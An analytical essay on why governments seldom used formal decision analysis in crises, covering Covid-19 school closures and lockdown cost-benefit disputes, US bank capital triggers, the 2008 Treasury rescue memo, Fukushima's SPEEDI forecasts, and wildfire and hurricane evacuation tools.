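Dillon, Bier and colleagues, who are decision analysts themselves, give two possible reasons for their profession's absence. Many decision-makers may not have known when the method could help, and analysts were perhaps "not sufficiently adept at inserting themselves into the policy process". This is an informed judgement that they did not test by surveying officials. The second reason is easier to believe because it criticises their own profession, whereas I'd expect analysts to assume that officials would use the method if they knew about it.

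Governments know decision analysis from other settings, so the gap seems to be in the offices that run crises. The works that Dillon and colleagues cite include decision analyses of American army base closures, sites for nuclear waste, the disposal of American and Russian plutonium, and energy policy in the Finnish parliament. None of these choices had to be made in a week. Decision analysts had also worked on pandemics, and in 2007 Vicki Bier, one of the four authors, co-wrote a report on decision support for pandemic planning in Wisconsin.

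Officials have good reasons to keep outside analysts away during an emergency. One New Zealand official expected every university in the country to start modelling the next outbreak the day it was announced, and did not want to manage an emergency while talking to "10 academics who all think their model is God's gift". Researchers complained that they didn't know whom to contact and that staff turnover in government kept ending the relationships they had built. Decision-makers also said that most graduate students, who do much of the work in universities, could not solve problems fast enough.

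British Columbia had no independent science panel, and some informants said the ministry preferred its own experts. By the time of the interviews, researchers in the province were running nearly 600 Covid-19 projects, and one informant said nobody really knew who was in charge of them. In the United States, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, social scientists had to build their capacity to give practical advice "on the fly". Epidemiologists had advisory committees to join in January 2020, but decision analysts mostly had to find their own ways to advise policymakers.

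A lack of analysts is an explanation that fits the Covid-19 record well. Austin and Norway, which made the most use of analysis, each had a team commissioned by the people in charge. But having an analyst does not guarantee that the method will be used. Grayson was a decision analyst, yet he ran the Price Commission without it.

### The price of stating a trade-off

A decision analysis records a minister's values in writing. If it treats a month of open schools as worth a certain number of deaths, opponents and bereaved families can quote it. Dillon and colleagues cite a 1997 article by the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock on "taboo tradeoffs", exchanges that people find offensive, such as putting a price on a life. A minister who says only that the government is weighing all the evidence gives critics much less to quote.

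The swine flu affair is the clearest example of officials fearing public blame, because Mathews, the health secretary, was already thinking about what voters would say after a disaster. Some of the New Zealand interviewees raised a similar fear. They thought the public would expect a level of precision from officials that models might be too uncertain to provide, and one warned against putting "scary numbers with high uncertainty in the public domain". A Canadian national official said that when the evidence is unclear, policymakers look at the media, the minister's wishes, the economy, public opinion and "who's attacking them in the opposition".

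Advisers often couldn't tell how officials had reached a decision. More than a third of Vickery's interviewees said the process was unclear, hidden or nonexistent. An American adviser described officials who ask for your opinion, thank you, and never tell you whether it made any difference. In British Columbia, the main theme of the interviews was uncertainty about which evidence reached the decision-makers and how. A politician avoiding blame would want this kind of vagueness, but haste and muddle also produce it, and we can't tell from the interviews what caused it.

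Vickery and colleagues argue that policymaking is opaque by nature, because policymakers constantly mix evidence with their own values, and a fully transparent process would have to leave the values out. Decision analysts would disagree, because their method records both beliefs about what will happen and preferences about what should happen, but keeps them separate. It may still be too politically risky for politicians to have their preferences recorded.

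Some officials objected to describing the choice as a trade-off. A senior Canadian health official called "economics versus health" a harmful description, since jobs, income, isolation and child development all affect health. They do, but somebody still has to compare the harms. Closing a school, for example, may protect a grandparent and set back a child. Cotton and colleagues note that none of their interviewees directly addressed the later criticism that officials had given too little weight to educational, psychological and economic harm.

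Norway's costings and the price England puts on a year of healthy life show that governments can state such trade-offs. In both cases, though, experts at some distance from ministers produced the figures.

The interviews include little direct testimony from the people who would take the blame. Vickery's team interviewed only advisers, partly because policymakers in several countries had recently declined other interviews with some of its members. The British Columbia sample included one elected official, who wanted a permanent science panel because politicians "aren't always the best at discerning scientific evidence". The case for blame avoidance as an explanation therefore depends on how well it fits particular decisions and on what advisers say about their ministers.

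### What preparation could change

The table ranks the explanations by how much of the record each accounts for. The ranking is a judgement, and the top two are close.

| Explanation | Fits best | Fits worst | Could preparation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts absent | Britain and the United States, 2020–21 | Price Commission, 1971 | Largely |
| Trade-offs bring blame | Swine flu, 1976 | Norway, 2020 | Only in part |
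| Too little time | First weeks of Covid-19 | Britain, autumn 2020 | Largely |
| Distrust, no interpreters | Parts of Canada | Britain, where ministers relied on forecasts | Largely |
| Plan for a different crisis | Influenza plans in 2009 and 2020 | New Zealand, 2020 | In part |
| First workable option | The first hours of a crisis | Any crisis that lasts for months | No |

The lack of analysts ranks first among the explanations because it accounts for both the use of analysis in Austin and Norway and its absence elsewhere. Fear of blame may partly explain why some governments lack analysts, since a minister who doesn't want to state a trade-off has no reason to invite someone whose job is to ask for one. Fear of blame might well rank first if researchers could question ministers as freely as they question advisers.

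Shortages of time, staff and access are the easiest problems to fix in advance. Between emergencies, a standing group could build the structure of a model, agree on its measures and get to know the officials who will use it. It could also clear up misunderstandings over definitions like those Shea's teams had to resolve during their exercise. Some work has to wait for the emergency, since nobody can estimate a new disease's severity before it exists. Several of the New Zealanders therefore went too far in thinking that modellers should do their work before emergencies and leave real-time forecasting alone.

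Exercises could give officials a few more patterns to recognise, but a few exercises are a poor substitute for 23 years of fighting fires. Written rules don't replace that experience either. Klein and colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could safely apply and found none. It is easy to write a rule that a crew should leave when the roof is about to collapse, but noticing that it is about to collapse takes skill. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, people trained in analytic methods chose better when they had enough time, but showed no sign of benefit when rushed.

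Governments can debate trade-offs between lives and other goods before a crisis, as Hallett recommends for intensive care beds, though the trade-offs will still be painful. A government that has consulted the public can at least say that the weights given to each weren't one minister's invention, but a later minister can still ignore them. People also disagree about values in ways that no analysis will settle. A Canadian provincial official observed that people will make different decisions from the same data because of their values, beliefs and experience.

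A government's preparations also lapse if nobody maintains them. A local official in Canada said that the province's public health agency had lost many experienced staff before Covid-19. By contrast, staff in New Zealand's programme against bovine tuberculosis, which possums spread to cattle, still use models to plan how often and how heavily to cull possums in each area. An early manager who believed in models made them a "rule of business" and trained the managers who followed.

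## Would decision analysis have produced better decisions?

Governments did not use decision analysis in most of these crises, but that was a mistake only if it would have led them to better choices. Its supporters can show that it would have made the choices clearer. Hardly anyone has measured whether it would have improved outcomes, and the published studies of the biggest choice, lockdown, contradict one another.

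### School closures under four rules

By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools nationwide, with little evidence on how much children spread the virus. Berger and colleagues used this choice to show what a formal analysis would look like. In their example, the government decides only how many weeks to keep schools shut, without knowing which of three epidemic models is right. In the influenza model, children do most of the spreading and every week of closure brings the same large benefit. In the coronavirus model, based on earlier outbreaks of related viruses, children hardly spread the disease and closing schools achieves nothing. In the mixed model, closures help alongside other measures, but less as time goes on. The costs of closure are the same in all three models and rise with each extra week.

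If the government knew the influenza model was right, it would close schools for 20 weeks. It would close them for 10 weeks under the mixed model and not at all under the coronavirus model. Since it doesn't know, the answer depends on the decision rule:

| Rule | Closure |
|---|---|
| Give the three models equal weight and go by the average | 10 weeks |
| Do the same, but with extra weight on bad results | 12 weeks |
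| Consider several sets of weights, including one that rules out the coronavirus model, and judge each closure by the least favourable set | 13 weeks |
| Assume the worst model is true | 20 weeks |

Suppose the cost of each week of closure rises steadily, reaching 10 units in the tenth week and 20 in the twentieth. At the tenth week, another week is worth 20 units under the influenza model, 10 under the mixed model and nothing under the coronavirus model. The average is 10, which equals the cost, so the government should stop there. The worst-case rule gives 20 weeks because it uses only the influenza model. If the coronavirus model were true, all 20 weeks would be a pure loss.

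The numbers are invented, so the table can't serve as advice. Berger and colleagues also left out local closures, other distancing measures, stopping and restarting, and uncertainty about the costs. Their example is useful because it separates the question of how children spread the virus from the question of how cautious to be, which officials tended to argue about at the same time.

Researchers were still studying the first argument five years later. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a modelling study of 74 countries, concludes that closures probably reduced infections and deaths in a large majority of countries, especially early on, and lowered peak pressure on hospitals in 72. It also finds that closures could make an epidemic worse in some circumstances. The benefits it finds count against the coronavirus model, at least for the first months, but the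 study doesn't show how long the benefits of a closure outweighed its harms.

Governments could have built on existing decision analysis when they considered school closures in 2020. Araz, Damien and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating school closure policies for cost effective pandemic decision making*, had combined an influenza model with decision analysis to compare thresholds for closing and reopening schools, treating the disease's severity and speed as uncertain. Officials might still have ignored an updated version. In *School in the time of Covid* (2022), the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta calls the long American closures a "moral catastrophe" and blames institutions that tilted decisions towards keeping schools shut. If he is right, officials would have had strong reasons not to act on an analysis that recommended reopening.

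### Plans that change with the evidence

Berger's imaginary government has to choose the length of the closure at the start, though real governments don't have to. *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning* (Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues, 2023) recommends that governments replace "predict and act" with "prepare, monitor, and adapt". As in robust decision making, officials would look for ways a basic policy could fail, then decide in advance which figures to watch and what to do when one reaches a set level. One reason to plan this way, according to RAND's *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), is that uncertainty about immunity, new variants and public behaviour kept modellers from seeing more than a few weeks ahead.

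The school example shows what such flexibility could be worth. Committing to 10 weeks costs 50 units in total. Suppose the government instead closes schools for four weeks and then learns which model is right. If the coronavirus model is right, it reopens them and saves 42 units. If the influenza model is right, it keeps them closed for 20 weeks in total and gains 50. If the mixed model is right, it reopens them at 10 weeks and gains nothing. The average gain is about 31 units, more than half the cost of committing to 10 weeks.

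This assumes that the government can find out, but four weeks with every school shut would teach it little about what happens when schools are open. It would learn more by reopening schools in some areas and not others, so the plan has to include a way to produce the evidence.

Hadjisotiriou and colleagues concede that there is "no hard evidence" that their approach works for pandemics, although they say it has succeeded in climate and water policy, where planners usually have years to decide. They offer one comparison, between South Korea and the United States, which found their first cases on the same day. South Korea monitored the outbreak closely and had contingency plans, while the United States relied mainly on forecasts. By March 2023, South Korea had recorded 665 deaths per million people and the United States 3,437. The comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ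 in so many other ways, and it doesn't show that anyone in South Korea used the formal method.

In *Making Good Decisions about COVID-19* (Fischbeck, 2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University say that most choices in the pandemic depended on the probability that a given person had the virus and the probability that they would pass it on. Nobody knew either, because governments used their scarce tests on people who already had symptoms. Those tests rarely changed a patient's treatment and gave policymakers almost no information about how many people were infected without knowing it. Rode and Fischbeck think governments should have tested random samples of the population from the start.

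The case for random testing is probably right for most of 2020, but weaker for the first weeks. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a random sample of 10,000 people contains about ten cases. A test that wrongly comes back positive for one healthy person in 500 would add about 20 false positives. Random testing becomes much more informative once the virus is common, but by then a government may already have had to act.

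### Opposite verdicts on lockdown

Critics of decision analysis can point out that economists who weighed the costs and benefits of Covid restrictions reached very different conclusions. Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, used information available on 3 April 2020 and found that social distancing in the United States would have a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. Allen (2021), in *Covid Lockdown Cost/Benefits*, reviewed over 100 studies and called lockdowns "one of the greatest peacetime policy disasters of all time".

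Thunström's team compared two scenarios. Without social distancing, 287 million Americans catch the virus. With distancing that cuts contacts by 38%, a figure from Australia's experience of the 1918 influenza, 188 million catch it. Distancing saves 1.24 million lives, partly because hospitals cope better. The team valued each life at $10 million, in line with the figure American agencies use. Such figures come from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. For example, somebody who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying implicitly values their life at $10 million. The benefit of distancing is $12.4 trillion, and the cost, the extra loss of economic output over 30 years, is $7.2 trillion.

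Allen's own calculation is for Canada, and measures everything in years of life. It borrows a thought experiment from the economist Bryan Caplan: how much of a year would the average person give up to live through it without lockdowns? Caplan suggested that two months was a conservative answer. For 37.7 million Canadians, that comes to 6.3 million years. Allen then assumed that Covid-19 deaths would have been 20% higher without lockdowns, or 4,543 more deaths among people who had about ten years left on average. That is about 44,000 years, so the costs were 141 times the benefits. (Allen's conclusion gives 281, twice the figure in the abstract and the table.)

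Thunström's team at Wyoming put costs at 0.58 times benefits, while Allen put them at 141 times benefits, a ratio about 240 times higher. Most of the gap comes from the number of deaths prevented. Thunström's team expected distancing to save about 3,800 lives per million people, about 31 times Allen's figure of about 120. The remaining factor of eight comes from how they priced a death and a lockdown. Part of the gap also comes from Canada's much lower death rate than the United States', and from Allen's addition of 20% to the deaths that occurred with restrictions in place.

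The number of deaths prevented depends mainly on what people would have done without orders. Thunström's team assumed people would not have changed their behavior. Allen counted more than 20 studies that separated the effect of voluntary changes from the effect of orders and found that the voluntary changes mattered more. Frightened people do stay at home, so this is a serious criticism of the early models.

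Voluntary distancing reduces the costs of a lockdown order as well as the benefits. According to Econlib's *Henderson versus Wolfers on Lockdowns*, the economist Justin Wolfers argued that if 90% of people would have kept their distance anyway, an order has only a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the costs. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research Update Drivers of Economic Decline* reports that legal orders had only a modest effect on the economy and that fear of the disease changed consumers' behaviour more. Allen's result requires lockdowns to have changed behaviour too little to save many lives, yet enough to make everyone lose the equivalent of two months of life. That is possible, since closures may have made young people miserable without protecting old people. But the two months is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. On Allen's figures for deaths, a lockdown breaks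 even only if the average Canadian would give up about ten hours of life to avoid it.

The other big difference is the value assigned to an old person's life, which matters because most people who died of Covid-19 were old. When Allen recalculated Thunström's result with values that fall with age, the net benefit of $5.2 trillion became a loss of $1.7 trillion. Thunström and colleagues had reported that their conclusion would reverse if a life was worth less than $5.85 million on average, and cited another study whose age-adjusted values came to $4.51 million.

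Broughel and Kotrous (2021), in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, show how much an estimate of net benefits can depend on the method used. They found that American stay-at-home orders and business closures had net benefits of $301 billion to $551 billion, compared with a scenario in which sick people isolate, their households quarantine and old people keep their distance. They valued each life at what the person would still have produced, including unpaid work at home, which averaged $338,000 per death and $138,000 for people over 85. They acknowledge that in theory this approach could count some deaths as a benefit. With a standard value of $11.3 million per life, preventing the same deaths is worth more than $10 trillion instead of about $0.3 trillion. They warn against comparing that larger sum with their estimate of costs, which leaves out losses such as time with family. Allen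 makes the same objection to Thunström's study.

| | Thunström and colleagues | Broughel and Kotrous | Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | United States | United States | Canada |
| Behaviour without orders | No distancing | Sick and old people take precautions | Most people already careful |
| Deaths prevented | 1.24 million | 0.94–1.04 million | 4,543 |
| Value of preventing one | $10 million | $338,000 | About 10 years of life |
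| Cost of restrictions | $7.2 trillion in output | $214–332 billion in output | Two months of life per person |
| Result | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |

Economists still disagree about the measures governments took against COVID-19. *Deciphering the COVID-19 Health Economic Dilemma (HED)*, a literature review, found little agreement on whether distancing was worth its economic cost. In UnHerd in November 2025, the economist David Paton rejected the UK inquiry's estimate that locking down England a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. He also complained that the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, never weighed the harms of lockdown against its benefits.

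### A minister with a day to decide

Decision analysts can fairly reply that explicit analysis is supposed to expose disagreements over assumptions. We can trace the gap between Thunström's team and Allen because both wrote their assumptions down. Ministers disagreed about the same things in 2020, but nobody can reconstruct their arguments in the same way.

The reply is less convincing if a decision is due tomorrow. A minister with Thunström's paper and one day to decide in early April 2020 would have got little help from its headline figure of $5.2 trillion, because it could change within a week. Between 20 and 31 March, Goldman Sachs changed its forecast for the American economy that year from a fall of 3.8% to a fall of 6.2%. The paper's result also held only if each infected person passed the virus to between 1.33 and 4.46 others at the start of the outbreak, and an early estimate from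 China was 5.7.

The break-even points would help more. Under the team's other assumptions, distancing is worth its cost if it cuts contacts by more than 19.6% and if preventing a death is worth more than $5.85 million. The minister's advisers can look for evidence on contacts, and by April 2020 mobility data already showed that people in most American states had begun staying at home before any orders. But advisers can't look up the value of a life. The minister has to decide whether an 80-year-old's death should count for less than a 30-year-old's, and a day is too little time to think that through for the first time. The analysis would narrow a vague argument about lockdown to two questions, which the minister and advisers would still have to answer.

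Ministers can also use analysis to justify a choice they have already made. In the Chicago Booth article, Hansen warns that leaders may look for the one model that supports the course they prefer. This is easy because published studies reach opposite conclusions. Berger and colleagues suggest including a decision analyst among the advisers. This might help, because the analyst could rerun the study the minister prefers with assumptions from the opposing studies.

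In the first days, the most a minister could reasonably get from decision analysis was probably a list of what the choice depended on and a date to reconsider it. Waiting for better inputs was dangerous when the number of Covid-19 patients in British intensive care was doubling within a week. By the autumn, governments had far better evidence on voluntary distancing and had had months to argue about values. The case that decision analysis would have improved decisions is therefore much stronger for the second lockdowns and long school closures than for March 2020.

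### What a fair test would take

Even that case rests on argument, because there is very little evidence on whether decisions turn out better when they are made with formal analysis. *Closing the Gap Between Decision Analysis and Policy Analysts*, written by decision analysts, only raises the question of whether more of their work would have improved choices about testing, masks and ventilators. *Assessing School District Decision-Making*, by Christian, Jacob and Singleton, notes how little research exists on the quality of American school districts' decisions. It compares districts' choices between in-person and remote teaching in 2020–21 with a model of rational decision-making under uncertainty. That comparison can show whether officials behaved as if they had done the analysis, but not whether doing it would have helped. Comparing places that did and didn't use analysis, such as Austin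 and the rest of Texas, could also mislead, because governments that commission analysis may be better run anyway.

One crisis can't show whether decision analysis helps either, since a good decision can turn out badly. In the outbreak example, waiting has the lowest expected loss, but there is a 30% chance that the disease is severe and the government regrets waiting. If analysis raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, a large improvement, a trial would need nearly 400 decisions with analysis and as many without to have a good chance of detecting it. National lockdowns are too rare for that, but school districts, hospitals and local health departments make thousands of comparable decisions. Researchers could offer an analyst to a randomly chosen half of them before the next epidemic and agree in advance on how to score the results. Scoring health, schooling and money separately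 would keep the test from depending on a single monetary value for a life.

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing crisis decisions made with and without formal decision analysis. A cheaper version would put teams of officials through the same simulated outbreak with the same deadline, giving some teams a decision analyst and others their usual advisers. The simulation would have to include surprises that the analysts hadn't built into their models, or it would favor the teams with analysts. The deadline matters because an analysis that improves a decision but delays it by a week may do more harm than good.

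## Have plans and triggers agreed in advance worked when a crisis came?

A minister with one day to decide gets little from an analysis started from scratch, so the potential value of decision analysis depends largely on work done before the crisis. Outside public health, too, bank supervisors, finance ministries, nuclear regulators, fire managers and coastal counties have prepared triggers, plans or forecasting tools in advance, and some of these have since been through real emergencies.

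### Capital triggers for banks

The clearest test of a trigger comes from American banking. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors saw banks weakening and put off acting. In 1991 Congress responded with a "prompt corrective action" law, which requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors are at risk.

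The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the levels in force during the 2008 crisis. The first two measures compare a bank's capital with its assets, counting safe assets for less than risky ones. The leverage ratio counts all assets equally.

| Category | Total capital | Core ("Tier 1") capital | Leverage ratio | What follows |
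|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Stricter measures, which can include removing managers |
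| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to pass all three tests to count as well or adequately capitalised. A growing bank with 9% total capital, 6% core capital and a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is too low, even though the other two figures pass.

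For 15 years hardly anything tested the system. Four banks failed in 2004, and none failed between June of that year and January 2007. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks. Only 30 were open and out of trouble.

The law was meant to protect the fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. All 270 failures of banks that had tripped a trigger cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without tripping a trigger, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, losses were one to three percentage points lower for banks that went through the process, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fund held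 $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 and had a deficit of $20.9 billion by the end of 2009.

That comparison somewhat understates the triggers' benefits. It covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the process rescued. It also misses what may be the main benefit, which is that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, according to officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund. Supervisors also valued the 90-day rule because it helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to give them more time, and because the notice let potential buyers inspect a bank, which raised their bids. So the triggers did get supervisors to act, which is more than most crisis plans achieve, but they acted late.

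The triggers often gave little or no warning because they relied on capital. When borrowers stop repaying, a bank's capital may not fall until it records the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1% at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that failed after tripping a trigger had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO built a statistical model that added earnings, bad loans and other early signs to capital. In early 2008, its estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20% for banks that later failed without tripping a trigger, compared with about 3% for healthy banks.

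Any earlier trigger will also catch some healthy banks. GAO describes this trade-off but doesn't quantify it. The calculation is the same as in the outbreak example. The average failure among the 270 cost the fund $246 million. Suppose that intervening early would save a quarter of that, about $61 million, and would cost $5 million in restrictions and staff time whether or not the bank was in danger. Intervening is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above about 8%. The one-quarter saving and the $5 million are invented, but a supervisor who had estimated the real figures could have set and defended a threshold between 3% and 20%.

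Supervisors also had early warnings. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. The law allowed supervisors to act on problems other than capital, but in many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only days before the bank failed or tripped a trigger. The law required them to act when a bank tripped a capital trigger but not when it went on a watch list, and they mostly waited for the trigger.

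In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. They considered them but added none, according to *Bank Regulation*, GAO's preliminary review of the March 2023 bank failures. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022, the year before they failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it when the bank failed. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed. The two failures had cost the insurance fund an estimated $19 billion as of the end of 2025. In June 2026 GAO was still pressing the FDIC to make its decisions about when to get tougher with a bank independent and evidence-based (GAO 2026).

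### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

Prompt corrective action dealt with banks one at a time, but the US Treasury also wrote an emergency plan for a collapse of the whole system. After the investment bank Bear Stearns failed over a weekend in March 2008, Treasury officials realised that they needed something ready in case things got worse. Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo of options that went through more than a dozen drafts that spring. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts that in April they and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, took it to Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve.

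Swagel (2009) lists the memo's four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Forecasts put American financial institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion, and the memo's writers envisaged a fund of $500 billion.

Paulson preferred buying the assets. He opposed almost anything that looked like nationalisation and thought talk of government ownership would frighten investors, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury.

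All of the options needed approval from Congress, and the Treasury did not ask for it. The economy was still growing, and officials could not imagine a divided Congress giving a Treasury secretary half a trillion dollars. They also feared that a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. In Swagel's view, the request could succeed only if Paulson and Bernanke announced that the financial system was about to collapse, and "by then it could well be too late."

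On 17 September, two days after the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, staff discussed options that largely came from the spring. Three days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House voted it down on 29 September, and American shares fell almost 9% that day. An amended bill became law on 3 October.

All four options are reflected in the law, but unequally. U.S. Congress' *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) centres on asset purchases. Insurance comes next, since the Treasury had to set up a programme to guarantee assets if it set up one to buy them. Refinancing appears in provisions on foreclosures and in changes to Hope for Homeowners, an existing scheme that had refinanced few loans by the middle of 2009. The law does not list buying stakes in banks among its main programmes, but allows it through the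 definition of "troubled assets", which includes any other financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, considers necessary for financial stability.

That clause mattered most because markets kept falling after the law passed, and within days the Treasury switched to putting money directly into banks. On 13 October the heads of the nine largest American banks agreed to accept it. By late January 2009 the programme had invested $194 billion in 317 institutions. A common gauge of fear is the gap between the rate banks charge each other for one-month loans and a nearly risk-free rate. That gap fell from about 3.5 percentage points to 1, but the FDIC had begun guaranteeing bank debt at the same time, so the fall can't all be attributed to the capital.

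On 12 November, Paulson cancelled the asset purchases he had favoured, before any had taken place. The insurance option had one large customer, Citigroup, and the government agreed to protect a $301 billion pool of the bank's assets against heavy losses. ProPublica's *Asset Guarantee Program* reports that the two sides ended the deal in December 2009 without the Treasury paying anything out.

Officials could probably have seen the problem with the auctions in April. Swagel's colleagues thought they needed to buy at least $200 billion of assets to make a difference, and expected to manage $5 billion to $10 billion a month. At that speed, buying $200 billion would take 20 to 40 months. There were also more than 20,000 mortgage securities to price. A dollar spent on assets removes a dollar of assets, whereas Jester and colleagues reckoned that a dollar of new capital supports $8 to $12 of lending.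 Anyone comparing the four options on speed and effect would have wanted a detailed design for capital injections ready in advance. Instead, the Treasury had to take the terms from "not far past the starting line to completion in just four days," in Swagel's words.

Swagel's defence is that Paulson would have got no Republican votes in the House for a plan that opponents could call nationalisation, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. If so, a better analysis would not have changed the request to Congress, but it could have changed what the Treasury prepared alongside it. Jester and colleagues say they doubted the purchase plan from early on and wanted any law to give the Treasury broad authority. All of this comes from people defending their own work. They differ on details such as how quickly the Treasury gave up on purchases, but agree that the list was useful and that the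 ranking was abandoned.

Getting legal powers early also proved valuable that summer. In July 2008 Congress gave regulators the power to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two huge companies that backed American mortgages, without further permission. Swagel writes that nobody expected regulators to use the power soon, but they used it on 7 September.

### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

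Japan's nuclear emergency plans included a forecasting tool called SPEEDI, developed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It combined weather forecasts, terrain and an estimate of the radioactive material leaving a reactor to map the doses people nearby would receive. Officials were supposed to use the maps when deciding whom to evacuate.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and with it the data needed to estimate the release. SPEEDI's operators ran it anyway, assuming a release of one unit an hour. The maps showed which way a plume would drift, but not how dangerous it would be. The government ordered people out in widening circles, to 3 km on the evening of 11 March, 10 km early on 12 March and 20 km by that evening. Ministers based the circles on what they feared might happen inside the reactors.

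The worst contamination went north-west on 15 March, when rain and snow brought it down. Some people from the town of Namie had fled that way and were sheltering in its path. Three government bodies had ordered SPEEDI runs, but none made sure that the prime minister's office or the towns saw them, and the public first saw a map on 23 March. The village of Iitate, well outside the circles, did not get an evacuation order until April.

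Japan's inquiries disagreed about how much the forecasts would have helped. The government's investigation committee thought that even maps without dose estimates could have helped towns choose better routes and times to leave. The parliament's commission doubted that anyone could have based the first evacuations on them. The commission's view is stronger for the first two days, because nobody knew when a reactor would leak, the wind kept turning, and a map for the wrong hour could have sent people into the plume. By 15 March, people were already on the move and radiation was escaping, so knowing the wind's direction was very useful. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator decided that evacuations should depend on conditions at the plant and on measured radiation rather than on SPEEDI's forecasts.

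Europe's counterpart to SPEEDI is RODOS, which research institutes developed with European Commission money after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It covers more of the decision than SPEEDI did. It forecasts the spread of radiation, simulates the effects of evacuation, sheltering and iodine tablets, and can rank strategies using weights that officials give to health, cost and disruption. Several countries have installed it and use it in exercises, but no European reactor accident since Chernobyl has required an evacuation, so it has not been tested in one. In the first hours of an accident, it would need an estimate of the release, just as SPEEDI did.

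### Tools that come out every season

Fires and hurricanes come every year, so the people who handle them get the practice that nuclear officials lack. Since 2009, American federal agencies have used the Wildland Fire Decision Support System to manage large wildfires. One of its tools simulates a fire under thousands of possible weather sequences and maps the chance that it will reach each place. The manager responsible for the land then publishes a decision in the system that states the objectives, the course of action and the reasons, and reviews it as the fire develops.

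The method this system replaced was closer to textbook decision analysis, since managers had to compare alternative strategies against stated criteria. The new system mainly requires a single course of action and better forecasts of risk. That suits people who work as Klein's fire officers did, starting with the first workable option and checking it for problems.

It is hard to tell from the records whether managers use the system to make decisions or only to write them up. A manager who studies the fire-spread map and then chooses leaves the same document as one who chooses on the drive in and fills out the form that night. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the time of each forecast with the time of the orders to crews, or ask managers for their choice before they saw the map. Documentation alone is still useful because it makes a manager state an objective, which British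 ministers often failed to do in 2020. But since managers are obliged to fill in the system, a high rate of use is weak evidence that it influences their decisions.

Hurricane evacuation tools have a narrower purpose. HURREVAC, software the US government provides to local emergency managers, combines the official storm forecast with studies of how long each area takes to evacuate. If clearing a county takes 24 hours and dangerous winds are expected in 40, officials must order the evacuation within 16. The calculation gives them a deadline in place of a vague worry about acting too early. It doesn't determine how likely a strike must be to justify moving everyone, so some counties add their own trigger.

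In 2022, Lee County in Florida had a plan that called for evacuating the lowest areas if there was a 10% chance of a storm surge six feet above ground. As Hurricane Ian approached, forecasts put the chance at that level or higher by Monday 26 September, when neighbouring counties were ordering people out. Lee County waited until Tuesday morning to order an evacuation, and the storm came ashore on Wednesday afternoon. Officials pointed out that the forecast track was further north, towards Tampa, but a 10% trigger is meant for storms that will probably go somewhere else. Lee County had more deaths from Ian than any other county.

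### What separates use from neglect

| | Legal force | Signal | Practice before the crisis | Who owned it | Room to depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital triggers | Strong | Late | Little | Each bank's supervisor | To act earlier, but not to skip action |
| Break the Glass memo | None until October 2008 | None set | None | The Treasury secretary | Wide |
| SPEEDI | An input to the emergency plan | Early, but dependent on plant data | Drills | Split among three bodies | Complete |
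| Wildfire system | A recorded decision is compulsory | Early | Every season | The land manager | Wide |
| Lee County's surge trigger | A county plan | Early | Hurricane seasons | County officials | Wide |

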